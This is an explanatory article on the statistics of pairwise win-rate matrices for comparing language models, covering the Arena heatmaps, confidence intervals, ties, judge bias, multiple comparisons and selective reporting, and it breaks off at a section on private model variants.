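# Pairwise win-rate matrices for comparing language models: significance, multiple comparisons and presentation

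## What is a pairwise win-rate matrix?

A pairwise win-rate matrix is a table for comparing language models. It has one row and one column per model, and each cell gives the share of battles that the row model won against the column model. In a battle, two models answer the same prompt, and a person or another language model picks the better answer. A battle is decisive if it does not end in a tie. Researchers usually colour the cells by value and publish the table as a heatmap.

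K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the table grows much faster than the list of models. Five models make 10 pairs and nine make 36. Arena (2026), a public website where visitors judge battles between models, listed 427 text models on 22 November 2026, or 90,951 pairs.

Take five invented models, A to E. Every pair has fought 200 decisive battles, each pair on its own separate prompts. A won 108 of its 200 battles against B, 115 against C, 122 against D and 138 against E. B won 106 against C, 117 against D and 130 against E. C won 111 against D and 124 against E, and D won 112 against E. As percentages:

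| Row model's win rate against: | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 54.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| B | 46.0% | – | 53.0% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| C | 42.5% | 47.0% | – | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| D | 39.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% | – | 56.0% |
| E | 31.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 44.0% | – |

The lower half of the table adds no information to the upper half. If A won 54% of its decisive battles against B, then B won the other 46%, and the two cells for every other pair also sum to 100%. If ties are counted, the two cells fall short of 100% by the share of ties. The diagonal is empty because no model plays itself.

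A win-rate matrix needs a second table of the same shape that gives the number of battles behind each cell. For the five invented models, every count is 200. On a real platform the counts vary a great deal, and a win rate of 54% might come from 27 wins in 50 battles or from 2,700 in 5,000. *Model Rankings*, the results page of a small arena run by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, shows the row model's win rate without ties in one table and the number of decisive battles in another, displayed together.

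### The Chatbot Arena heatmaps of May 2023

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the academic research group LMSYS, and it published matrices of this kind from the start. LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported the first results on 3 May, covering nine models and about 4,700 votes that visitors had cast in roughly a week. A visitor typed any prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models side by side and voted. The site showed the models' names only after the vote.

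One heatmap in the post showed the number of battles for each pair. The counts were uneven because LMSYS first favoured certain pairings based on a prior guess at the ranking, then switched to drawing pairs at random, and added one of the nine models near the end. An even spread would have given about 130 votes per pair, including ties. A second heatmap showed the fraction of non-tied battles that each model won against each other model. A third showed the fractions expected from the models' ratings alone. LMSYS compared the last two by eye and concluded that the ratings predicted the win rates relatively well, but it gave no measure of fit.

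Three weeks later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) presented the same kind of matrix for 17 models, based on 27,000 votes, and called it a "win fraction matrix". In it, Google's PaLM 2 won 53% of its battles with Vicuna-13B, even though its rating was 12 points lower. Arena now ranks the nine models from the first release between 393rd and last out of 427.

### Votes and scores

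The Arena matrices record preferences, so the value of a cell depends on the judges and the prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the platform, reports what happened when a random sample of battles between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-13B was judged again. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of them by the visitors' votes, 89.4% and 86.9% according to two graduate students who checked the facts, and 78.8% when GPT-4 was the judge. Prompts matter even more. GPT-4 beat the larger Llama-2-70B 96.7% of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but 53.3% of the time on 30 prompts about film recommendations. GPT-4-Turbo judged both sets.

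Two models therefore have a true win rate only for a given stream of prompts and judges. Chiang and colleagues define the win matrix this way, with each cell as the average vote expected when the site shows that pair. The heatmap on the page shows estimates of these averages from a finite number of votes. Their site deliberately showed some pairs more often to concentrate votes on models of similar strength, so they divide each vote by the probability that the site chose that pair.

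Many benchmarks don't use votes. Instead, every model answers the same questions and receives a score for each. The results can be shown in a score-difference matrix, where each cell gives the difference between two models' average scores. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes one for nine models on 160 accounting tasks. Its 36 cells, one per pair, give the row model's score minus the column model's in percentage points. Claude Fable 5, at the top, scored 3.8 points higher than Muse Spark 1.1 and 32.4 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B, at the bottom. If a table shows both cells for a pair, they sum to zero. Two equal models have a difference of zero, whereas in a win-rate matrix they have a win rate of 50%.

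When two models answer the same questions, a question that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question, and noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question cancels the question's effect. Arena-style data have this advantage only within a battle. According to the notes to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of 128,287 human votes, prompts almost never recur across pairs, so the cell for A and B and the cell for A and C are based on different prompts.

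The two tables also allow different patterns. If every model has answered every question, and A averages four points more than B and B one point more than C, then A averages five points more than C. Win rates don't add up this way, and they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Votes and scores differ less than they seem to, because scores can also be converted into pairwise wins. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gave its models 413 legal research questions and marked each answer as a pass or a fail. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus 4.8 failed. On the other 322, both models passed or both failed. The 91 questions on which they differed can be treated as decisive comparisons, and Opus 4.8 won 57% of them.

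Both kinds of matrix raise the same statistical problem. Each cell is an average over a limited sample of prompts or questions, so another sample would have produced a somewhat different number. Readers also look at many cells together. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, has 78 pairs to test on each metric.

### Four statistical terms

If someone repeated the comparison of A and B with 200 fresh prompts, A would probably not win exactly 108 battles again. It might win 101 or 113, even though neither model had changed. The standard error of the win rate is the typical size of this chance variation, expressed as a share of battles. Halving it takes four times as many battles.

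A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. If many teams ran the same comparison and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Benchek and colleagues put Muse Spark 1.1 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1. They compute their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recomputing the result. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the results vary. Since the interval extends below zero, the data are compatible with GPT-5.6 Sol being better at accounting.

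The null hypothesis is the assumption, made for the sake of calculation, that two models are equal, so that the true win rate is 50% or the true score difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under that assumption. For the split of 52 questions to 39 in *Legal Research Bench*, the p-value is 0.173, so two equal models would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 17 times in 100. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

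People often misread these quantities, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the misinterpretations, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two models are equal, so a p-value of 0.173 does not mean that they have a 17% chance of being equal. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that this mistake and the belief that a significant difference must be a large one were both common, even among people with advanced statistical training.

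### From cells to ratings

Nobody can take in 90,951 pairs, so leaderboards compress the matrix into one number per model. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every model a positive strength. If two models have strengths s and t, the first beats the second with probability s/(s + t), so a model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 in three decisive battles out of four. Chiang and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which a and b are the logarithms of the two strengths:

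P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The formula depends only on the difference between a and b, so adding the same amount to every model's number changes no prediction. Chiang and colleagues can therefore set one model's number to zero and measure the others relative to it. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the numbers that make the observed votes most probable.

Leaderboards mostly print the results on the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised a rating system for chess players. On this scale a rating gap of d points corresponds to

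P(higher-rated model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ratings in logarithmic form are converted to Elo points by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant that sets the overall level. Because the constant is arbitrary, the leader's 1,527 points on Arena in November 2026 are meaningful only relative to other ratings on the same list.

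The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. In the invented example, A beat B at odds of 108 to 92, or 1.17, and B beat C at 106 to 94, or 1.13. The product is 1.32, which gives A a predicted win rate of 57.0% over C, close to the 57.5% in the matrix. The assumption also means that far fewer numbers are needed. With one model's rating fixed at zero, four ratings describe the ten pairs in the example, and 426 describe the 90,951 pairs on Arena. The ratings also give a predicted win rate for two models that have never been compared, such as one that Arena retired in 2023 and one that it added this autumn.

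Chatbot Arena first used the Elo procedure from chess, which updates two ratings after every game in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits human players because their skill changes. To get stable ratings, LMSYS had been shuffling the order of the votes 1,000 times. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley–Terry, because most language models do not change between votes and it had the complete record of votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) explains the switch. The new method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The ranking hardly changed, but the confidence intervals, which had been too wide, improved.

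LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has since released ranking code that still computes Bradley–Terry ratings with 95% confidence intervals. A May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes extra terms in the fit for one new source of votes, including a correction for voters who favour the model on the left.

### What a reader wants from the table

The matrix of the five invented models looks orderly. Every cell above the diagonal is over 50%, and the win rates rise steadily from left to right along each row. It is hard to look at it without starting to answer questions such as these:

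- Is A better than B? The cell reads 54%, which is eight wins more than an even split of 200.
- Is A the best of the five? That takes four cells, all of which have to be right together.
- Is the order A, B, C, D, E correct from top to bottom?
- Are B and C about equally good, given that 53% is so close to half?
- Is the step from D to E bigger than the step from C to D? The cells read 56.0% and 55.5%, a difference of one battle.
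- How much better is A than E, and would someone who used both notice?
- Would A also win 69% of its battles against E on the reader's own prompts?

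## How uncertain is a single cell?

A won 108 of its 200 decisive battles against B. Count each battle as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and the 54% in the cell is the average of 200 ones and zeros. If A's true win rate is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate of 54% over 200 battles, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The product p(1 − p) hardly changes between win rates of 35% and 65%, so 50/√n points is a good approximation for any close pair. It gives 5 points for 100 battles and 1.6 for 1,000.

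If A and B were equal, every decisive battle would be a coin toss. A's wins would average n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The sign test measures how far the actual result lies from an even split, in units of that standard deviation. With W_A and W_B for the two models' wins, the formula is

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05. For A against B, z is 16/√200, or 1.13, and the p-value is 0.26. A cell with 200 battles needs at least 114 wins, or 57%, for z to exceed 1.96. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same formula and shows that the bootstrap gives practically the same answer.

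### The Wilson interval

The simplest 95% interval is the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for lopsided cells with few battles. On the 30 programming prompts LMSYS tested, GPT-4 had a 96.7% win rate against Llama-2-70B. Treating this as 29 wins in 30 gives an interval from 90% to 103%.

Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every true win rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from p itself and not from the observation. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96:

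(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-4's 29 wins in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this interval for win rates because the simple interval covers the true value less reliably near 0% and 100%. The choice matters little near 50%. The Wilson interval also agrees with the sign test, since it excludes 50% exactly when z is beyond 1.96.

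| Result | Win rate | Standard error | z | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wins in 10 | 60% | 15.5 points | 0.6 | 31% to 83% |
| 60 wins in 100 | 60% | 4.9 points | 2.0 | 50.2% to 69% |
| 600 wins in 1,000 | 60% | 1.5 points | 6.3 | 57% to 63% |
| A against B, 108 in 200 | 54% | 3.5 points | 1.1 | 47% to 61% |

A heatmap would show the first three results in the same colour, although the first is compatible with a model that loses two battles in three and the third leaves no real doubt about which model is better.

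### Shared questions

Suppose now that A and B also answer the same 1,000 benchmark questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 60 | 710 |
| A wrong | 40 | 250 | 290 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 900 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and applies the sign test to the other 100. A alone solved 60 of these and B alone solved 40, so z = (60 − 40)/√100 = 2.0.

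Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of questions. The 2-point difference (71% minus 69%) would then have a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.05 points, and z would fall to 0.98, which is too low to distinguish the difference from noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gap with the formula for the variance of a difference:

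Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The unpaired calculation leaves out the last term. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is usually positive, and subtracting it reduces the standard error. In the example, the two models' results have a correlation of 0.76, and the paired standard error is 1.0 point. Matching that precision with separate question sets would take about 4,200 questions per model.

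A z of 2.0 is only just past the line, and here the details of the test matter. Wins come in whole numbers while the normal curve is smooth, so many analysts subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, uses this version:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the two models got right. With 60 and 40, the result is 3.61, below the 3.84 needed for a p-value of 0.05. The correction raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.057, and an exact binomial calculation also gives 0.057. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 such questions and the corrected formula otherwise. If a claim that A is better depends on which version of the test the analyst picked, the evidence for it is weak.

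Pairing doesn't always help this much. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models scored between 24% and 29%. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 differences between models were significant at the 0.05 level with or without it. When models guess a lot, their results on individual questions are probably less correlated.

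Arena votes are already paired within each battle, so the sign test on decisive battles is the same calculation as McNemar's test.

### Ties

The win rate in a cell can also depend heavily on how ties are counted. Of the 1,000 shared questions, A won 60, lost 40 and tied 900. Its win rate is 60% if ties are excluded, 51% if each tie counts as half a win, and 6% if wins are divided by all comparisons, as some tables do.

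The evidence that A is better is the same under the first two conventions, with z equal to 2.0 in both. If ties are dropped, A is 10 points above an even split and the standard error is 5 points. If ties count as half wins, A is 1 point above and the standard error is 0.5 points.

Combining a win rate with the wrong count gives a misleading z. Applying the formula for wins and losses to a 60% win rate and 1,000 questions gives a z of 6.3, which is too high because the 60% excludes ties. Using 51% instead gives 0.6, which is too low because the formula assumes that every result is a 0 or a 1, and most of these are ties scored as 0.5.

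Draws are common enough on arenas for this to matter. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of battles from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that read images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the battles in each set were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. The study switched off these updates in four rating systems and used the ratings before each battle to predict its result, including draws. Accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not improve accuracy.

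They then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they drew, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps. The accuracy gains are small and the grades come from a single model, but the results suggest that draws depend mostly on the prompt. That favours leaving ties out when asking which model is better. Someone choosing between A and B still needs the share of ties, since it shows how often the choice would make no difference.

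### Why some cells are thin

On a live platform, the site decides which pairs get votes, which is why LMSYS divides each vote by P, the probability that the site chose that pair at that moment. For a given pair, each win for the row model counts as 1/P and every other vote on the site as zero. The estimate is the average over all T votes:

estimated win rate = (1/T) × Σ (win/P)

Suppose the site collects 10,000 votes and shows A against B with a probability of 2%, or about 200 times. Each win for A counts as 50, the inverse of 2%. If A wins 108 battles, the sum is 5,400, and dividing by the 10,000 votes gives an estimate of 54%. If the site shows the pair 210 times instead and A still wins 54% of the battles, the estimate is 56.7%. This variation in the number of battles raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 5.2.

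In return, the estimate stays correct on average when P depends on earlier votes. A plain share of wins can be biased in that case, for example if the site stops showing a pair as soon as a lucky streak makes it look one-sided.

LMSYS deliberately made P depend on earlier votes. Under its adaptive rule, a pair's probability of being chosen is proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its confidence interval. Each additional vote shrinks the interval less than the one before, so if two pairs have equally variable votes, the one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen next as the one with 100. LMSYS tested the rule on simulated votes, generated from ratings fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, random sampling needed 6,800 votes and adaptive sampling needed 4,400. For the ratings, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200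 votes to 16,400. A precision of 0.2 is also too coarse to separate a 54% win rate from 50%.

With many models, no sampling rule can give every cell enough votes for a precise estimate. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) analyses a public file of 1,799,991 Arena votes on 129 models. Those models form 8,256 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 218 votes. At the usual tie rate, about 140 of those would be decisive, giving the win rate a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Arena has not published the sampling rule it used to collect these votes, so outsiders can't weight them with LMSYS's formula.

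In practice, votes are spread very unevenly across pairs. Some sites concentrate votes on models of similar strength, so unequal pairs get few. Arena also retires models from battles, for instance when a newer version appears, and two models that were never active at the same time have an empty cell. New models have little data too. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes, unless its developer withdraws it. Across 50 opponents, 1,000 votes average 20 per cell, which gives a standard error of at least 11 points.

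### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. A different set of questions might suit the model better or worse, which Wang calls data noise. The model might also answer the same question differently on another try, which is prediction noise. The total variance is the sum of these two variances.

Wang measured these components across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Prediction noise was usually the larger part of the noise in the paired difference between two models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model and problem, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. Pairing removes much of the data noise because similar models struggle with the same questions. It doesn't remove prediction noise, because the randomness in one model's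 answers is independent of the randomness in the other's, but averaging many answers to each question reduces that noise.

Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, for two models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
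| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

To find a difference reliably, and not just when luck helps, the true difference must be larger than the last column.

Many publications give only the scores, so nobody else can calculate a paired standard error from them. Wang offers a rule of thumb for this case. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

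SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the model's accuracy and N is the number of questions. For A and B on their 1,000 shared questions, the rule gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The true figure is 1.0, because these two models agree more than most. Using the rule would lower z from 2.0 to 1.4, so it is worth getting the results for individual questions. The rule also fits poorly on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance. Wang's data come only from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so it is unclear how well the rule applies to votes.

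Some leaderboards run each model several times on the same tasks and compute intervals from the spread between runs. Those intervals include prediction noise but not data noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks 17 models on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

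Arena votes don't have this problem. Each vote usually involves a new prompt and a new answer from each model, so the ordinary standard error of a win rate already includes both kinds of noise.

### Related prompts and voters

All the formulas so far assume that the results are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption because they include several questions about one text, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a text may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians call these groups of related questions clusters.

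Miller corrects for clusters by taking the ordinary variance and adding the product of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. These products average out to zero if results within a cluster are unrelated, which leaves the variance unchanged, but if the results are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, it ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. These factors are for a single model's score; for a cell, the same correction is applied to the paired differences.

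Votes can also be clustered by voter. If each voter casts m votes, and any two votes by the same voter have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If 20 people had each cast ten of the 200 votes on A and B, with r = 0.2, the factor would be 2.8. The standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.9 points, and the 200 votes would give about as much precision as 71 independent ones.

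The average Chatbot Arena voter contributes little, since LMSYS counted 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, or 2.7 each, spread over many pairs. Repeated prompts are a bigger concern. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of identical and nearly identical prompts, both within and across months. Arena's own analysis code drops some of the votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts, which removes about 130,000 of the 1.8 million votes in the public file. Clustering by voter matters more in a small in-house evaluation with a dozen raters, where the bootstrap should resample whole raters, not single votes.

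### Errors that more battles do not remove

The standard error describes chance variation around whatever the judge prefers on average. If the judge's preferences differ from those of the people who will use the model, the cell settles on the wrong number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula. Let π be the share of battles in which people prefer A, q₁ the probability that the judge picks A when people do, and q₀ the probability that it picks B when people do. The judge's win rate for A is then

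π × q₁ + (1 − π) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose people like models A and B equally, so π is 50%, but the judge is biased toward A's style. It correctly identifies 90% of A's true wins but only 70% of B's, the rates used in the main illustration of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The judge's win rate for A is then 60%. Even though the models are equal, z is about 2.0 after 100 battles and about 6.3 after 1,000.

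Researchers can reverse the formula if they have people label some of the battles and estimate q₁ and q₀ from the labels. Without such a correction, nominal 95% intervals never contained the true value in some of the tests in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). But the correction can mislead if it uses the same error rates for two models that the judge doesn't treat alike. Fiedler tested this with judges that marked answers as right or wrong, and in one case the corrected difference favoured the weaker model with high confidence.

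Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that adding answer length to the Bradley–Terry formula can't measure how much a judge favours long answers if each competitor has one fixed length and its own quality rating. Raising the quality ratings of all the competitors with long answers while lowering the assumed bias by the same amount leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. In their data, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the win rates came from quality and how much from length bias. Presenting the same content in a short and a long version does separate the two. The bias also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, whereas the strongest of the 15 judges showed no such preference.

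The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add another error, which does not shrink with more battles. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 Arena battles with five versions of the instructions, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. Intervals from a single combination covered that target reasonably well with 100 battles, but with 2,000 battles their coverage fell to 78%, because they had narrowed around that combination's average. Averaging over several judges reduced the error more than any other change.

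Human voters also make mistakes. Graduate students who rechecked Arena battles for LMSYS agreed with visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

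## What goes wrong when every pair is read at once?

If two models are equal, a test at the 5% level still declares one of them better 5% of the time. Someone who tests a single pair takes that risk once, but a whole matrix contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If none of the models differ, the expected number of false positives is

0.05 × K(K − 1)/2

This gives 0.5 for 5 models, 9.5 for 20 and 49.5 for 45. For the 427 text models on Arena it would be about 4,500.

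The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family of tests. A single test of two equal models avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If m tests are independent, they all avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95^m

For the ten pairs of five equal models, that is 40%.

In the invented matrix, six of the ten cells reach the 57% needed for significance: A against C, D and E, B against D and E, and C against E. Five equal models would produce an average of 0.5 significant cells, so these five are clearly not all equal. Any one of the six results could still be due to chance. A's 57.5% against C is the most likely to be, since it is only one win above the minimum.

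Large gaps easily stay significant after a correction for the number of tests. In the accounting results of Benchek and colleagues, 34 of the 36 differences did, and the other two were between models next to each other in the ranking.

### Tests that share a model or a set of questions

The ten tests in the invented example are independent because each pair had its own prompts. A lucky run for A against B has no effect on A's battles with C. But on a benchmark, A has one score, which is used in every comparison that involves A. If the questions happen to suit A, then A looks too good against B, C, D and E at once.

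If the chance errors in the models' scores are independent and each has variance σ², the differences A − B and A − C each have variance 2σ². Both include the error in A's score, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is 1/2. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) derives the same value for several models measured against one opponent. Question difficulty that affects every model equally cancels out of each difference, so it doesn't change the correlation. Two differences with no model in common, such as A − B and C − D, can also be correlated if A and C are versions of the same model and fail on the same questions.

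None of this changes the expected number of false positives. Expected values add up whether or not the tests are related, so ten tests at the 5% level still give 0.5 on average. But the false positives arrive in clusters. One lucky score produces several of them together, and more repetitions of the benchmark produce none, which lowers the family-wise error rate. The last column here assumes equal models, errors of equal size and the correlation of 1/2 just derived:

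| Models | Pairs | Expected false positives | Family-wise error rate, separate prompts | Family-wise error rate, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 45 | 990 | 49.5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If a model narrowly beats five others on the same benchmark, those wins are weaker evidence than five narrow wins on separate sets of questions. Comparisons between Bradley–Terry ratings have the same weakness, because an error in one model's rating affects every gap measured from it.

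### The most striking cell

Each cell is the true win rate plus chance error. The most lopsided cell in the matrix tends to be one where that error exaggerates the true difference.

When models are equally good, any departure from a 50% win rate is sampling error. If every pair has its own 200 battles, the most lopsided win rate is typically about 56.5% among five equal models, about 60% among 20, and about 62% among 45. A 60% win rate over 200 battles has a p-value of 0.005, which would be good evidence of a difference if the pair had been chosen in advance. But 20 models form 190 pairs, and chance alone typically produces a win rate of about 60% in the most extreme of them.

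When models do differ, the most extreme win rate in the matrix usually shows correctly which of the two is better but overstates the gap. A's 69% against E is much too far from 50% to be chance, but a rerun with 200 new prompts would be more likely to give a result below 69% than above it.

The top score in a list has the same problem, known as the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size using 173 models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to estimate the excess on the full set. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that to luck.

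The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A new record by half a point is therefore poor evidence of a better model, although some of the seven may reflect real improvements, since the previous record holder's score had probably benefited from luck too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues also tested the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7 across 14 benchmarks.

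Sorting has a different effect on neighbours, because it puts models with close scores next to each other. Yang and Chen tested 394 pairs of neighbours from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights. The higher-ranked model was significantly better in only three pairs, whereas a one-sided test at the 5% level would give about 20 significant results for 394 randomly chosen pairs of equally good models.

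### The significance filter

Many readers look only at the significant cells, and some published matrices leave the others blank. This selection also exaggerates the differences between models, even if every test is done correctly.

Suppose A's true win rate against B is 54% and they fight 200 battles. A needs at least 114 wins, or 57%, for a significant result, so any significant result in A's favour overstates its true win rate by at least three points. A reaches 114 wins about 22% of the time, and its win rate in those cases averages 59%, which is 9 points above an even split instead of the true 4.

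More battles weaken the filter:

| Battles | Lowest significant win rate | How often a true 54% reaches it | Average win rate when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 66% |
| 200 | 57% | 22% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 73% | 54.7% |
| 2,000 | 52.2% | 95% | 54.1% |

With 50 battles, about 7% of the significant results even favour B. Cells with few battles therefore produce the largest significant differences, which are also the least reliable.

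Confidence intervals don't correct this. Across all repetitions with 200 battles, about 5% of the intervals miss the true win rate of 54%. Among the repetitions with a significant result, about 13% miss it, because selecting for significance keeps the repetitions where chance moved the observed win rate furthest from 50%.

### Comparisons that nobody reports

A team might test 36 pairs and write about the one that came out well. The other 35 still count towards the correction, because the team could have written about a false positive from any of them instead. In an *evalci* example with nine models, the discussion covers only the eight pairs of neighbours, but the correction covers all 36 pairs. A reasonable rule is to count every comparison that the team would have reported if the result had been interesting.

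Testing the same pair repeatedly as data accumulate also adds comparisons. Suppose A and B are equal, and a team tests them at the 5% level after every 40 battles, up to 200, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but it is lower here because each test reuses the earlier battles. With no limit on the number of battles, the team would eventually find a significant difference between any two equal models. The same problem affects anyone who watches a live leaderboard and announces a lead on the day it becomes significant.

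Splitting prompts into categories also multiplies the number of cells. In November 2025, Arena added eight leaderboards for different occupations, including law, medicine and software. If the 200 battles for each pair in the invented example were divided evenly among eight categories, the matrix would gain 80 cells of 25 battles each. Even if all the models were equal, about four of those cells would be false positives. A model would also need to win 18 of 25 battles, or 72%, to be significantly better in any category, so only large observed differences would pass the significance filter.

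The choice of judge gives a team still more chances to get a favourable result. If a team ran all 15 of Messing's combinations of judge and instructions and published only the one most favourable to its own model, the table would show one attempt out of 15. The attempts are correlated because they use the same battles, but choosing among them still inflates the result.

### The best of 27 private variants

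A developer could train 27 variants of a model, test them all on Arena under anonymous names and publish only the one with the best score. Readers of the public matrix would see one new row, but not the 26 variants that scored lower.

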